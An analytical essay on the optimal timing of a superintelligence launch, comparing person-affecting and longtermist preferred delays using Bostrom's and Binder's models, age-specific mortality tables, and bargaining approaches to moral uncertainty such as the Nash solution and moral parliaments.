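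Alexander doubted that a total halt would work for more than a few years, because other countries could go on building AI, and better algorithms and chips would eventually let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, though he could imagine a halt that gained a few decades. He also put the chance that a world without AI would end in mass death or severe social decline within a century at more than 50%, well above his 20% chance that AI would destroy the world. The 50% figure is a personal guess and includes outcomes much milder than extinction, but a longtermist who shared even part of his fear of a world without AI would want a shorter halt than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

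### Early and late pauses

A pause of a given length can add very different amounts of safety depending on when it starts. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Alexander reported that the organisers of the debate could not find anyone to argue for that policy. Many participants thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model, so the pause would not slow them down.

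A more serious worry was compute overhang, the build-up of unused computing power during a pause. Chips would keep getting better and cheaper while companies waited. When the pause ended, companies would use all the new computing power at once, and AI would advance in one jump instead of in steps researchers could study. Alexander thought such a jump would be more dangerous than gradual progress.

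An early pause might also use up people's willingness to pause. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Unheeded warnings could have a similar effect if no disaster follows. Alexander described a "surgical pause" as an alternative. Developers would wait until just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have the most advanced systems to study, and then stop for no longer than their lead over less careful rivals. This is close to the pause in Bostrom's model, but Alexander acknowledged that nobody may know when dangerous AI is about to arrive or how large the lead is.

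Bostrom says the front-runner now leads by only a few months. A company that used up a four-month lead could have the whole burst, which in the example would cut the risk from 20% to about 14%. It could not have the fast year as well unless its competitors agreed to wait or a government made them. Greenblatt's Plan C, with its lead of two to nine months, has the same limit. So a pause of more than a year would probably need an agreement among rivals, even if everyone accepted Bostrom's figures.

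Overhang affects late pauses too. Kokotajlo says that if countries on the verge of letting AI improve itself agreed to stop and the deal later collapsed, they might race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before. The longer the pause, the worse a collapse would be, so this is another reason an extra year may add less safety than the one before. He wants any deal to provide for destroying data centres built after it began, so that a breakdown would return the world roughly to where it started. Governments might find this provision harder to accept than the pause itself.

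There is still a case for slowing down early. Governments could practise inspecting data centres before the stakes were at their highest, and a modest first agreement might make a longer one easier to reach. *AI 2040* combines slower development through the early 2030s with a halt once AI systems outperform top human experts. Kokotajlo and Bostrom both see value in stopping when capable systems exist, but Kokotajlo also wants slower development beforehand because he doubts that a short pause at that point would be enough.

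### Why early gains help the two sides agree

A bounded pause works best when most of the safety comes early and the pause covers that period. In Bostrom's scenario with the burst, people now alive would launch after 1.3 years, while longtermists following Binder's rule would wait about 33. These dates are further apart than in the example with steady progress of 20% a year. But the first 1.3 years raise humanity's chance of success from 80% to 89.4%, and the other 32 would raise it only to 92.2%. The pause that people now alive prefer therefore gives longtermists about 77% of their possible gain, compared with 55% in the steady example.

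When progress is steady, people now alive also lose less expected life for each further gain in safety. Extending the wait from 3.2 years to six would raise the longtermists' share of their possible gain from 55% to 79%, while people now alive would lose about 21 of their 1,169 expected years. In the burst scenario, one extra year after the fast stage would take a similar amount from them, 22 of 1,215 years, but improve humanity's chances by only 0.4 points. A deal in that scenario would probably end the pause soon after the fast stage, and longtermists would have little reason to insist on decades more.

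Both calculations assume that the parties know when the fast stage will end. If it lasted two years instead of a few months, a pause with a fixed end date could end just when research was most productive, unless the deal allowed the date to change based on safety tests.

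## Do all living people want the same delay?

Even if only living people count, no single delay suits all of them. The 3.2-year delay in the example is best for someone with 40 years left. By the same formula, someone with 60 years left should want to wait 4.9 years, and someone with 20 years left only about half a year. Anyone with less than about 17.6 years left should want a launch today, because the chance of dying during even a short wait outweighs the added safety. A patient with two years left should accept an immediate launch at any catastrophe probability up to 69%, even though a year of research would cut that risk by a fifth.

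### How age changes the best delay

The formula assumes that a person's chance of dying is the same every year, but it is tiny in youth and doubles roughly every eight years of adult life. For a 30-year-old with 45 years left, the formula gives a 2.2% chance of dying this year, when the true figure is nearer 0.1%. The difference matters because a good launch would give her the same 1,400 years whether it came at 30 or 80, so her decision about waiting another year depends on her chance of dying in that year. The launch rule still works if one replaces *m*₀ with her death rate at the moment of launch.

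The next table does this for people whose death rate is 0.1% a year at age 30 and doubles every eight years, which roughly matches actual life tables. The calculations are new and otherwise use the example's assumptions.

| Age | Chance of dying this year | Years left without superintelligence | Best delay if the death rate stayed constant | Best delay with a rising death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
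| 30 | 0.1% | 45 | 3.7 years | 13.1 years |
| 50 | 0.6% | 27 | 1.7 years | 7.0 years |
| 60 | 1.3% | 19 | 4 months | 4.3 years |
| 70 | 3.2% | 13 | none | 1.6 years |
| 80 | 7.6% | 7.5 | none | none |

Only people over about 77, with nine years or less to live, now want an immediate launch. A 20-year-old would wait 16 or 17 years, about as long as the longtermist would. Purely self-interested people can therefore disagree about pace as widely as the two moral camps do.

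Demographers know a similar pattern from vaccination. *Can AI Do Formal Demography?* (2026) explains that, where mortality rises with age in the usual way, a treatment that removes the same share of everyone's risk of death saves the most years of life per person among the oldest. They have fewer years left to save, but their much higher risk more than makes up for this. On the table's figures, such a treatment would save an 80-year-old about 13 times as many years as a 30-year-old. With superintelligence the imbalance is greater, because a successful launch would give each of them 1,400 years. The 80-year-old has a 7.6% chance of dying during a year's wait and so loses about 107 years in expectation, while the 30-year-old loses only 1.4 years.

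### Is the 40-year assumption right?

Bostrom arrived at 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. That is a reasonable estimate of how long the average living person has left, but the model turns it into a yearly death rate of 2.5%. At that rate, about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die in the first year. The actual figure is 62 million, or 0.76%.

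With a death rate of 0.76% instead of 2.5%, the launch threshold in the example falls from 9.8% to 3.0%, and the best delay grows from 3.2 years to 8.5. That delay is slightly too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age during the wait. If the rate reached 0.9% by the eighth year, which is a guess, the best delay would be 7.7 years.

The average person can have 40 years left even though only 0.76% of people die each year, because much of the world is young and most young people will not die for decades. Life expectancy is the right number for comparing a launch with never launching, so the 97% result from the now-or-never calculation still holds. But comparing a launch this year with a launch in eight years requires the death rate over those eight years.

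Bostrom does not discuss this gap in the paper, and nobody raises it in the long discussion under the LessWrong edition. One reader there recomputed a table and found a misprint, and others complained that 1,400 years was arbitrary. Bostrom told them not to focus too much on exact numbers, since he meant the models to illustrate general patterns. That is fair, but this simplification biases the results in one direction, making waiting look about three times as deadly as it is.

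How much the correction matters depends on the other assumptions. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after launch, it raises the best delay from 1.5 years to just under four. In the scenario with a burst of safety progress and no discounting, a pause of 1.3 years is still narrowly best, because the remaining risk is 10.5% and the level of risk that would justify waiting through the slower years that follow falls from 32% to about 12%. Even in that scenario, a 30-year-old would want to wait about ten years.

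Bostrom's death rate therefore gives a delay of 3.2 years, but about eight years is a better estimate of what living people as a whole should want. That reduces the gap with the longtermists' 17 years from about 14 years to about nine.

### Priority to the worst off

The analysis so far has given a year of life the same weight whoever lives it. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and Bostrom argues that this shortens the best delay. The old and the sick may not live until AI is safer to launch. The poor and the miserable have less to lose from a disaster and more to gain from a success.

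The launch rule can include this by using a weighted average of people's death rates. If extra weight on the old and sick doubled the average from 0.9% to 1.8%, the best delay would fall from 7.7 years to 4.6. To bring it back to 3.2 years, the weights would have to raise the average to 2.5%, nearly three times the real rate.

Poverty has less effect in the model than illness does. Suppose someone's life is so hard now that it would be ten times better after a launch. Without discounting, and with Bostrom's death rate, she would wait 3.1 years instead of 3.2. With a 3% discount rate, the improvement cuts her wait to less than four months.

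Poor countries also have younger populations, so their people may have more time to wait. Bostrom replies that youth narrows but does not close the gap in remaining years of life between rich and poor countries. He seems to be right about this, but the death rate during the wait matters more for the timing. Japan, which is rich and old, has a higher death rate than Kenya. At any given age, poor people die sooner and have more reason to hurry, but a poor country as a whole may have less reason to hurry than a rich one.

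### Have the old had their share?

Giving priority to the worst off requires deciding whether the old or the young are worse off. The old are worse off if we count the years people have left, but the young are worse off if we count the years people have already lived, and giving the young priority favours a longer delay. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to count the years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, with only one dose available. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because he has lived less so far.

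He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, people now around 80 probably do worst on that measure, because today's children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most newborns will. This again favours speed. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the comparison, and he leaves the answer open.

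On a rival view he calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is bad for a person, but living far beyond 70 is not much better than living to about 70. This would lengthen the delay considerably. Most of the 1,400 years would lose their value, though a better quality of life might still matter. The old would have little at stake, while an early launch could kill the young before they reached 70. If half of all deaths come after 70, leaving them out would cut the relevant death rate to about 0.45% and raise the best delay from 7.7 years to roughly 11.

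Bioethicists have a related "fair innings" view, on which it is unfair to die before reaching a normal lifespan, so people who haven't reached one deserve priority for care. Bostrom points out that if living to 500 became normal, the lifespan that counts as a fair innings would presumably rise too. By that standard nobody alive has had a fair innings, and the view would favor the young over the old much less.

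He replies mainly that people who make the full-cup argument confuse age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that now come with it. If medicine restored people's health and their friends were still around, he sees no reason why life should lose its value at 70. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people deciding on the patients' behalf underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time.

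The study is good evidence that old people in poor health still want to live, but it does not settle what the young owe them. Someone can agree that an 80-year-old would enjoy another thousand years and still think a 10-year-old's claim not to be killed in the next decade is stronger. The fair innings view rests on this judgment about fairness, which the reply to the full cup does not address.

### Care for relatives, the dead and the unborn

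Bostrom is right that care for children and care for parents roughly cancel out on average, but he overlooks how much mutual care changes what individuals want. Suppose an 80-year-old and her 30-year-old grandson each care as much about the other's life as about their own. If each considered only their own life, she would launch at once and he would wait 13 years. Together, they want the delay with the highest total for the pair, which is only 1.2 years on the table's figures because she is in much more immediate danger than he is. Relatives who care about each other would therefore disagree less about pace, mostly because the young would want shorter delays.

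Concern for descendants in general does not cancel out in this way. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a study of how the risk of death makes people impatient, finds that purely selfish people treat their own mortality and the risk of human extinction alike. For people who also care about their descendants, having children is a hedge against their own death but not against extinction, which would kill their descendants too. With the real death rate, people who cared about humanity's survival as much as about their own 1,400 years of life would want to wait about ten years.

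These models give no weight to the dead, who have no years left to gain. One reader of the LessWrong edition suggested that a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct and revive people who have died. If so, almost everyone who has ever lived would have a stake in eventual success, and deaths during a delay would be less final, so safety would matter more than speed. The idea is too speculative to quantify.

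A narrow person-affecting calculation made today also gives no weight to people not yet conceived, although a child born in the second year of a delay will have as much to lose at launch as anyone else. Another reader argued that governments do care about such people, since they plan decades ahead on climate and centuries ahead on nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on these things than on the current population, and often leave future generations with large debts. Both can be right, since governments may care about future people but less than they care about the current population.

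### How could the living settle on one delay?

All these preferences are inferred from death rates and assumptions about what people value. Neither Bostrom nor Häggström cites a survey of how views on the pace of AI vary with age. In a note, Bostrom warns that what people say they want may differ from what would serve their interests. For example, groups may hold different beliefs about how dangerous AI is, and some people may want it sooner for profit or glory. So a poll in which older people wanted AI to slow down would not refute the model, because they might doubt that the extra centuries of life would come.

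If the model is roughly right about people's preferences, the living could choose the delay with the highest average life expectancy, give extra weight to the old and sick, or vote. In the model, each person's life expectancy rises with the length of the delay until it reaches the best delay for that person, then falls. The delay that the median person prefers would therefore beat any other in a majority vote. The median person is a little over 30 and would wait about 13 years. If only adults voted and the median voter was 40, the winning delay would be about ten years.

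The following table, also a new calculation, gives the expected years of life for a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old under each rule.

| Rule | Delay | Expected years at age 30 | Expected years at age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | none | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Extra weight for the old and sick | 4.6 years | 1,297 | 849 |
| Highest average | 7.7 years | 1,343 | 592 |
| Majority vote of everyone alive | 13.1 years | 1,365 | 224 |

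A vote doesn't account for how much each person gains or loses. Moving from the majority's choice to the delay with the highest average life expectancy shortens the 30-year-old's expected life by 22 years, less than 2%, and more than doubles the 80-year-old's. That is a strong reason to prefer the average to the vote, even for someone who gives the old no special priority. Moving further, to a delay of 4.6 years, takes another 46 years from the 30-year-old and gives the 80-year-old 257 more. Far more people are near 30 than near 80, so whether this further move is worthwhile depends on whether one thinks the old are worse off.

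Häggström's demand for consent from a solid majority of the world's population would lead to a longer wait than a simple majority vote. If two-thirds of everyone alive had to agree before a launch, the deciding person would be about 20, since roughly a third of the world is younger than that. She would want to wait 16 or 17 years. Under that rule, people who care only about the living would choose almost the same date as the longtermists, so the two groups would have little to bargain over.

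## How does bargaining turn two preferred delays into one policy?

In the example, people now alive would choose a delay of 3.2 years and longtermists would choose 17. Someone who finds both views partly convincing still has to support a single delay. In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about his work with the philosopher Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) suggested that such a person give each moral theory some probability of being true and imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to that probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and she does what the parliament decides.

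To protect minorities, Bostrom has the delegates believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small faction. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so the person the delegates represent never has to act on a lottery. In his example, a person assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism. She would live mostly for herself but might donate part of her income to research on existential risk, because the utilitarian delegates would give up influence on other decisions to get that.

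Philosophers now call this picture the moral parliament. Bostrom returned to it in 2026, when he replied to a reader's criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by saying that the person-affecting stance might be "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". On that reading, the short delays in his paper are what one group of delegates would ask for before bargaining.

Bostrom called the parliamentary model a kind of metaphor, and it leaves a lot open. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a comment in which the commenter admits that the model has no rule for setting the agenda and no full account of which threats the delegates may make. Newberry and Ord (2021) worked out the voting side in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. A launch date for superintelligence seems easier to treat as a pure bargain, for which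 there is a formula.

### The Nash solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. Each theory scores every option. Its gain from an option is that score minus its score for the disagreement point, which is what happens if bargaining fails. For two theories with scores *A* and *B*, the Nash solution is the option *x* that maximises

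(*A*(*x*) − *A*(*d*))^*w* × (*B*(*x*) − *B*(*d*))^(1 − *w*),

where *d* is the disagreement point and *w* is the person's credence, or degree of belief, in the first theory. Only options that neither theory ranks below *d* are eligible. With equal credences, the solution is simply the option with the largest product of gains.

The product rule comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), and the case for it rests on four conditions that a reasonable deal should meet. No other available deal should be better for one party and at least as good for the other. Changing the units in which one party measures its values should not change the deal. Parties in identical positions should gain equally. Removing options that nobody chose should not change the deal. Only the product rule meets all four conditions. Unequal credences replace the condition about equal gains, and Roth's *Individual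 Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1977) showed that the first condition can be replaced with the requirement that each party does better than it would without a deal.

Longtermists have most reason to dispute the condition about unavailable options. It implies that the agreed delay would be the same if nobody could wait longer than eight years, so their hope of waiting 17 years doesn't affect it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that the condition is open to question, since a party's aspirations might reasonably affect what it settles for, and some rival bargaining rules drop it.

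The condition about units matters most here. If longtermists count expected future lives, a hundred trillion of them if all goes well, instead of humanity's chance of success, the product for every delay becomes a hundred trillion times larger, so the same delay still has the largest product. Adding a constant to one side's scores also changes nothing, because the constant cancels when the disagreement point is subtracted. So nobody has to say how many years of life for people now alive are worth one percentage point of humanity's chance of survival. For the same reason, longtermists gain no influence by raising their estimate from a hundred trillion future lives to 10^45.

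### The deal in the example

Suppose the two views have equal weight, both sides accept the same forecasts, and somebody launches immediately if they fail to agree. The agreed launch date depends heavily on this last assumption. The person-affecting value is the number of years people now alive can expect to live, and the longtermist value is humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. The figures below are new calculations from Bostrom's and Binder's formulas, with gains in humanity's chance of survival given in percentage points.

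| Delay | Catastrophe probability | Expected years for people now alive | Humanity's chance of success | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 | 80.0% | 0 |
| 2 years | 12.8% | 1,163 | 87.0% | 304 |
| 4 years | 8.2% | 1,167 | 91.4% | 536 |
| 6 years | 5.2% | 1,147 | 94.2% | 389 |
| 8 years | 3.4% | 1,115 | 95.9% | no deal |

The product peaks at a delay of about 4.2 years, when the catastrophe probability is 7.8%. People now alive can then expect 1,166 years, and humanity has a 91.8% chance of success. Any delay from 3.7 to 4.8 years gives a product within about 3% of the highest, so the second digit of 4.2 means little.

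The deal falls only one year after the date preferred by people now alive and almost 13 years before the longtermists' preferred date, partly because the fallback is an immediate launch. People now alive would rather launch today than wait longer than about 7.7 years, so they would reject any later date, including the longtermists' 17 years. An immediate launch is also the worst of these outcomes for longtermists, who gain from any delay and so are in a weak position to hold out for a long one.

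The shapes of the two curves matter too. People now alive lose very little by waiting slightly past the date they like best, but the loss grows with each year. They lose about three of their 1,169 expected years by going from 3.2 to 4.2 years, about nine more in the next year, and about 13 in the year after that. The same three years raise humanity's chance by 1.9, 1.5, and 1.2 points. The Nash solution is where the proportional changes in the two sides' gains balance. At 4.2 years, one more month would raise the longtermists' gain by a little over 1% and cut the other side's by about as much. By five years, further waiting cuts the gain of people now alive more than twice as fast as it raises the longtermists'.

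People now alive get 93% of their largest possible gain, and longtermists get 66% of theirs. The bargain still helps the longtermists, since a delay of 3.2 years would have given them 55%, and they give up almost nothing for the extra year.

These results all use Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5%, which is too high for the years of waiting. At a more realistic 0.9%, people now alive would choose a delay of 7.7 years if they decided alone, and the Nash solution would be about 9.6 years. That is still much closer to the delay they prefer than to the one longtermists prefer.

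If one view has more weight than the other, the deal moves towards its preferred delay. Someone who gives the person-affecting view 75% of the weight should support a delay of 3.6 years, and someone who gives it 25% should support 5.2 years.

### Favourite theories and expected value

Instead of bargaining, she could follow whichever theory she finds most probable, an approach known as "my favourite theory". She would then back a delay of 3.2 years at 51% credence in the person-affecting view and 17 years at 49%, while the Nash delay changes by about three weeks over the same range. The favourite-theory rule also depends on how one counts theories. Someone who gives 40% to the person-affecting view and 20% to each of three slightly different longtermist views would launch after 3.2 years, although she thinks it 60% likely that some form of longtermism is right. The Nash solution avoids this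 because the exponents add up, so three similar theories with 20% each have the same influence as one with 60%.

Most philosophers who write about moral uncertainty instead recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option. One multiplies each theory's figure by one's credence in the theory and adds up the results. The usual objection is that theories have no common scale, so nobody can say how many units of utilitarian welfare equal one broken promise. The objection is weaker here than in most cases, because a longtermist and someone with a person-affecting view can both count years of life and can agree on what a year is worth to a person who already exists.

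If the two views share a common scale, though, the size of the future dominates the result. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) gives the example of a donor who is 60% confident in total utilitarianism and 40% in a person-affecting view. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would have her spend her whole budget on reducing existential risk, even if she were only 1% confident in utilitarianism. Plant objects that a view she barely believes can "bully" the others if it assigns high enough stakes. The next table applies the three rules to the launch date. Its expected choiceworthiness calculation counts the 8 billion people now alive and a hundred trillion future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, at 70 years each.

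| Credence in the person-affecting view | Favourite theory | Expected choiceworthiness, in years of life | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.2 years | 11.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 3.2 years | 16.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 50% | tie | 16.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 10% | 17 years | 17 years | 6.3 years |
| 1% | 17 years | 17 years | 7.5 years |

With the highest estimate, 10^45 lives, a credence in longtermism of one in a trillion trillion would be enough to fix the delay at 17 years. Many people find that fanatical, and the problem is now known as fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are unsure that it is a mistake. If the future might really contain that many people, a longtermist can ask why a small chance of being right about their importance should count for so little. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any way of handling uncertainty that avoids fanaticism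 will be either too timid about large prizes or inconsistent in how it ranks options.

The bottom row of the table shows that the Nash solution can also be fanatical. Someone who is 99% confident in longtermism should apparently accept a delay of 7.5 years rather than 17 because of a view to which she gives 1% credence. If that 1% falls to one in a million, the delay still cannot exceed 7.7 years, because no deal may leave the person-affecting side worse off than an immediate launch would. At exactly zero, the delay jumps to 17 years. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that, in general, a theory with very little credence can determine the outcome when the disagreement point is good according to that theory and terrible according to its rival. They add that knowing why this happens does not make it any more acceptable. This seems to me a serious defect in using immediate launch as the fallback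 for a single person's reflection, though it may be a fair description of a negotiation with someone who can actually launch.

### A closer rival

Expected choiceworthiness can also keep the size of the future from dominating the result if one first normalises the theories, for instance by setting each one's best option to 1 and its worst to 0. This gives every theory equal influence, much as the Nash solution does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat a rule of this kind as the main competitor to bargaining.

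The normalised rule depends heavily on which options one lists. In the example, with equal credences, it gives 6.2 years if the options are all delays from zero to 17 years. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest normalising only over options that no other option beats for both sides, which here means delays from 3.2 to 17 years, and this gives 8.2 years. Including only delays that both sides prefer to an immediate launch gives 4.1 years, almost exactly the Nash figure. The Nash solution is the same for all three lists, provided the disagreement point stays where it is, but as the 1% case showed, it depends heavily on that point. With a delay of 8.2 years, people now alive would have about 1,111 expected years, fewer than if somebody launched today, and a rule that adds up scores does not prevent such a result.

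The two rules also treat gambles differently. Maximising the product of gains is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of their logarithms, so the Nash solution ranks an act that gives two theories 1.5 each above one that gives them 2 and 1, while a simple average ranks the two acts equally. But the 1.5 can itself be the average of a good result and a bad one, so the Nash solution does not always favour a compromise over a gamble. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a donor torn between a charity for poor people and one for animals. Under the Nash solution, splitting his money is no better than giving it all to one charity chosen by a weighted coin flip, though people who like splitting don't have such a gamble in mind. This is not a problem for launch dates, since for any lottery over dates there is a fixed date that both sides like at least as well.

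In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, mainly because it treats gambles oddly and depends on how one divides up decisions. In the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) call it an open question which is better. Of the same two approaches, Plant tentatively prefers bargaining. The example doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that the choice between the two rules may matter less than the choice of fallback or of options.

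### One issue at a time, or everything together

If a decision has only two options, and failing to agree would leave each side with the one it likes less, the Nash solution is a lottery in which the chance of each side's preferred option equals the credence in that side. *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a set of slides by Greaves, describes someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is fine and marginally nicer than going without, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. Bargaining gives a 90% chance of eating the meat. That seems wrong, since one side barely cares about the outcome and the other cares a great deal, but the formula doesn't reflect this difference in a single yes-or-no choice.

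Bargaining can reflect how strongly each view favours an option when several choices are settled together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She is split evenly between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours giving to reduce extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours giving to the homeless and strongly opposes killing. If she settles the two questions separately, she flips a coin for each, and a quarter of the time she kills someone and also neglects extinction risk, which both theories rate very low. If she settles them together, she lets the two die and gives to reduce extinction risk, which both theories rate nearly as highly as their preferred outcome.

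A similar problem arises with the launch date. Suppose the two sides decide each year whether to launch or wait another year. For the first 3.2 years both want to wait. After that one side wants to launch and the other doesn't, so they flip a coin every year until it comes up launch or year 17 arrives. The launch comes after 4.2 years on average, the same as under the single deal, but people now alive can expect 1,161 years instead of 1,166, and humanity's chance of success is 91.5% instead of 91.8%. Both sides lose a little, which they could have avoided by agreeing on a date at the start.

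So it seems better to bargain over more choices at once. Newberry and Ord point out that if a person settles every choice she will ever face in one grand bargain, her decisions can't together be worse, according to all her theories, than some other sequence would have been. But nobody could work out what that bargain recommends, and any smaller bundle is workable but somewhat arbitrary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining, because expected choiceworthiness gives the same advice whether choices are taken together or separately, as long as the issues are separable. That holds only if the theories' scales stay fixed. If they are normalised afresh for each choice, both of Jenny's questions are ties when she takes them separately, but letting the two die and giving to extinction risk clearly comes out ahead when she takes them together.

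The 4.2-year figure comes from a bargain over pace alone, and it is hard to say whether including other issues would raise or lower it. Longtermists might concede a lot on those issues in exchange for a later launch, since they think almost nothing else matters as much. But someone who counts only people now alive has 1,400 years per person at stake, and may not accept anything else in exchange for them either. If both sides care far more about pace than about everything else, adding issues would not help them much.

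### Can theories bargain at all?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories do not actually negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if utilitarianism and common sense failed to agree. On their account, the theorist chooses this disagreement point so that the formula gives sensible advice. Their candidates include each theory's worst available result, a lottery between the theories' favourite options, and doing nothing.

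The argument from Nash's conditions is weaker when the bargaining is between theories rather than people. A deal between two people should leave each better off than no deal, because otherwise one of them would refuse it, but a theory can't refuse a deal. The reason to protect the person-affecting view from a result worse than an immediate launch must therefore be fairness to a view one takes seriously. Someone who is 99% confident in longtermism may not see why humanity should accept a chance of survival several percentage points lower in order to be fair to a theory.

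The formula also has a technical problem. Greaves notes that it gives almost no guidance once a person gives any credence to a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. That theory gains nothing from any option, so the product of gains is zero for every option. Anyone who thinks there is a slight chance that nothing matters would get no advice about when to launch superintelligence. In practice one would leave such theories out, which seems reasonable, but the formula gives no reason to do so.

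Voting cycles are a problem for the parliament more than for the Nash solution. With three or more theories, as Newberry and Ord acknowledge, *A* can beat *B*, *B* can beat *C* and *C* can beat *A*. A vote on pace alone would avoid such cycles, as the vote among people of different ages did, because each view's score has a single peak.

The bargaining metaphor fits two camps of people better than two theories that one person is weighing, because governments, companies and campaigners can refuse a deal, and their refusal has a definite result.

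## What happens to each side if they fail to agree?

The 4.2-year deal assumes that someone launches superintelligence immediately if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this fallback, or disagreement point, crucial to any bargain, partly because a side that gains little from agreeing can hold out for better terms. New calculations for this example show that a different fallback can nearly double the agreed delay, even with equal weights and the same forecasts.

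| If the talks fail | Expected years for people now alive without a deal | Humanity's chance of success without a deal | Agreed delay | Expected years with the deal | Chance of success with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate launch | 1,120 | 80.0% | 4.2 years | 1,166 | 91.8% |
| Permanent ban | 40 | 0% | 5.9 years | 1,149 | 94.1% |
| Fifty-fifty lottery between 3.2 and 17 years | 1,047 | 93.9% | 8.2 years | 1,111 | 96.0% |

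People now alive do fairly well from an immediate launch, so they have little to gain from a deal. If the launch came after 5.2 years instead of 4.2, they would lose about nine expected years, nearly a fifth of the 46 they gain from the deal. If failing to agree meant a permanent ban instead, almost any launch date would give them more than 1,000 extra years, and losing nine of those would hardly matter.

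The lottery is much better for longtermists than an immediate launch because it gives them a 50% chance of the 17-year delay they want. They would therefore refuse any delay shorter than about 5.7 years, while people now alive would refuse any delay longer than about 11.4 years.

The ban row has a zero because Binder's model assumes that humanity fails unless it eventually launches superintelligence safely. Some longtermists place more value on a world without superintelligence. If they rated a ban half as good as certain success, the agreed delay would be 7.5 years, and if they rated it 90% as good, the delay would be 12.6 years. The delay grows because longtermists who mind a ban less can more credibly hold out for one.

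The fallback matters less if people die at a more realistic rate of 0.9% a year during the wait. The agreed delay is then 9.6 years with immediate launch as the fallback, 10.2 years with a ban, and 11.5 years with the lottery.

### The case for a lottery

A person weighing moral theories has to choose the fallback herself. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call their candidates only "reasonably natural" and find none uniquely compelling. They give no separate argument for the lottery, which they call the random dictator, but it is attractive because each theory starts with influence equal to the person's credence in it, regardless of what reckless outsiders might do.

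The lottery also removes the worst defect of using immediate launch as the outcome if the sides fail to agree, which is that a theory with only 1% credence can veto every option it ranks below immediate launch. In the lottery, that theory has only a 1% chance of setting the launch date, so someone 99% confident in longtermism would support a delay of 16.7 years instead of 7.5.

One weakness of the lottery is that it uses only each theory's top option, even when another option is almost as good by that theory's standards. Launching after 15 years instead of 17 changes humanity's chance of success by no more than about 0.05 percentage points, but it gives people now alive 43 more expected years. If the longtermist ticket led to a launch after 15 years instead of 17, the agreed delay would fall from 8.2 years to 7.8. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also note that the lottery is undefined when a theory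 has several options tied for first.

Another possibility is that each theory gets its own worst available result if they fail to agree. The compromise then depends on which options are available. If a permanent ban is one of them, it is the worst result for both sides, and the compromise is a delay of 5.9 years. If the only options are delays from zero to 17 years, the compromise is a little over six years. If the options exclude every delay that is worse for both sides than some other delay, the compromise is 8.2 years, the same as with the lottery.

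Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the example of a grant-maker, Abdullah, to explain why the shortest list is best. He has three serious applications and a fourth that proposes injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals. Neither of the moral theories he is torn between ranks the fourth above any of the others. Adding the fourth should not change how he chooses among the other three, but it could if his fallback were the worst result on offer.

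### Can each side have its own share of the pace?

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) propose a fallback, based on ownership, for when moral theories fail to agree. They imagine Jane, who wants to give away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Many people think she should split the money in proportion to her credences. The paper explains this by treating each theory as a trader in a market who owns a share of her money proportional to her credence in that theory. If the traders cannot agree on anything better, each spends its own share as it likes.

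They argue for a proportional split as the fallback because it gives each theory a fair share and explains why a deal should improve on it. This split is also close to what some large donors already do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead choose a fallback by asking whether the resulting advice is good.

The shares are only a starting point, because separate spending can be wasteful. Suppose Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, which implies that adding happy people is good, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. If she spends half her money according to each theory, one half pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the two cancel out. Malaria nets would be better than this split according to both theories, so Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that all the money should go there. A donor who gave half her money to a campaign for faster AI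 and half to a campaign for a pause might waste it in much the same way.

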